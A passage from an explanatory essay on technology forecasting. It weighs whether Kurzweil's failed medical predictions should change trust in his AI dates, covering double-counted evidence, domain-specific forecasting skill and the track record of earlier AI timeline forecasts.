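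Advocates can also be selective in their examples. In the comments on *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, readers listed fields with slow progress that Kurzweil had left out, including nuclear power, skyscrapers and household cleaning devices. The speed record for piloted aircraft dated from 1976. Others answered that cars had become much safer, though not much faster, and that yearly percentage growth is common across technology.

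The commenters also argued about how to measure progress within a field. One complained that Kurzweil based his solar power forecast on total installed capacity, which was growing exponentially, when buyers care about power per dollar. Another cited data in which the cost of a complete solar system had only about halved between 1998 and 2010. Both measures are accurate, but they lead to very different forecasts.

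One remedy is to choose the fields and measures beforehand, as the 2022 tournament did. Its participants underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what the superforecasters expected. Whether people seem to expect too much or too little of technology therefore depends on which field one looks at.

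### Counting the same evidence twice

Forecasters may multiply likelihood ratios only when the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once we assume a hypothesis is true, learning one piece doesn't change how likely the others are. The medical evidence is mostly not independent. New drugs are scarce and expensive largely because most candidates fail, and a small number of new drugs does little to lengthen lives. A critic might therefore count much of the same evidence repeatedly by treating the scarcity of new drugs, the high failure rate in trials, the rising cost per drug and the slow growth in life expectancy as four separate pieces of evidence against the Singularity. If the forecaster in the example entered "few treatments" four times, A would fall to 0.001, and A and B together would fall to 0.32 instead of 0.45.

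Optimists can make the same mistake with AI, because new proofs, better test scores and better programming may all come from the same few models. Counting "fast AI progress" twice would raise A and B from 0.77 to 0.93.

A forecaster's successes can overlap in the same way. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a report on how volunteers graded Kurzweil's predictions, noted that someone could make a thousand predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes, and nearly all of them would come true or fail together. Kurzweil's predictions are more varied than that, but many depend on the same trends in computing, so his record contains fewer separate tests than predictions.

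### Getting A's rewards from B's evidence

In the last row of the table, "AI soon" has a probability of 0.77, but 0.62 of that comes from B, in which medicine lags. The forecaster initially thought that if AI accelerated soon, there was an even chance that medicine would too. By the end, that chance has fallen to one in five. Evidence of fast AI progress can't raise that chance, because such progress is equally probable under A and B.

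Advocates who cite AI's progress to promise cures therefore need separate evidence that stronger AI would shorten trials or choose better drugs. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania similarly distinguishes the prediction that AI will improve quickly from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first prediction has clearly been right, but asks where the growth and job losses are.

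The lack of large effects on output or employment so far is weak evidence against a later transformation. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that most forecasters, including himself, had not expected such effects by now. Because both sides predicted this, its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### Do bad medical forecasts discredit an AI forecast?

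Kurzweil's failed predictions about medicine could also count against his dates for AI by showing that he is a poor forecaster. Whether they show this depends on how well a good forecaster would have done on the same questions.

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a forecaster's general method has a 30 percent chance of being unsound, and that an unsound method would get medicine wrong 90 percent of the time. If medicine is so hard to predict that a sound method would get it wrong 60 percent of the time, a wrong forecast raises the chance that the method is unsound only from 30 to 39 percent. If a sound method would get it wrong just 20 percent of the time, the chance rises to 66 percent.

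Kurzweil backed torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug that failed, but Pfizer backed it too, so that miss is weak evidence about his method. His forecast that people would soon gain a year of life expectancy every year is stronger evidence, because it went against figures he could have checked.

Luu thinks this fault appears throughout Kurzweil's work. In his review of well-known futurists, those who applied a few big ideas to every subject generally did badly, whether or not the ideas were correct. The more accurate forecasters knew their subjects deeply and learned from earlier errors. Luu also finds that Kurzweil stretched the data in computing, his own field. Kurzweil forecast that the growth rate of computing would keep rising, at a time when chip engineers widely expected the recent burst of unusually fast progress to end. He based this forecast partly on a data point from before silicon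 chips. This is a better reason to doubt his AI dates than anything in his record on medicine, because it concerns the data those dates are based on.

There is also good evidence that forecasting skill depends on the subject. AI Impacts' *Forecasting methodology* lists past performance in the same broad domain first among the factors that correlate with success. The list draws on the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* credits knowledge of the domain too, but also intelligence and open-mindedness, which should carry over between fields. Yet Todd found that superforecasters, who have the best record on world politics, underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did.

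AI models also forecast some fields better than others. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), models averaged 0.481 when predicting the timing of advances in AI, but only 0.286 in medicine and 0.272 in biology. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), however, models did best on health questions. Many of those questions may have been easier, because health questions are often about whether an announced event, such as a drug approval, will happen as planned. A model that forecasts near-term events in a field well may therefore not forecast scientific discoveries in that field as well.

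Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted in 2016 that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation of why they didn't. He had based his idea of the job on a former student who only interpreted scans and never talked to people, and he hadn't foreseen that cheaper readings would lead hospitals to do more scans. Both errors were about medicine, so they give little reason to distrust what he says about neural networks.

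The track record of earlier AI forecasts is the most relevant one for estimating AI dates. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated, without any data on drugs, how much computing power training human-level AI would take and when developers would have it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of her assumptions held up, but her date in the 2050s now looks about twenty years too late. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in the field by October 2026.

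Some AI forecasts have been about right or too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI was advancing at about 65 percent of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close on most tests. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, for example, the forecast was 40 percent and the actual result was 40.7 percent. On a test of hacking skill, though, the median forecast was 20 points too low.

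Someone who trusts Kurzweil's 2029 date less because his medical predictions were wrong will usually move it later. The record of AI forecasts gives little support for moving it much later, since the biggest errors have come from people who expected AI to take longer than it did.
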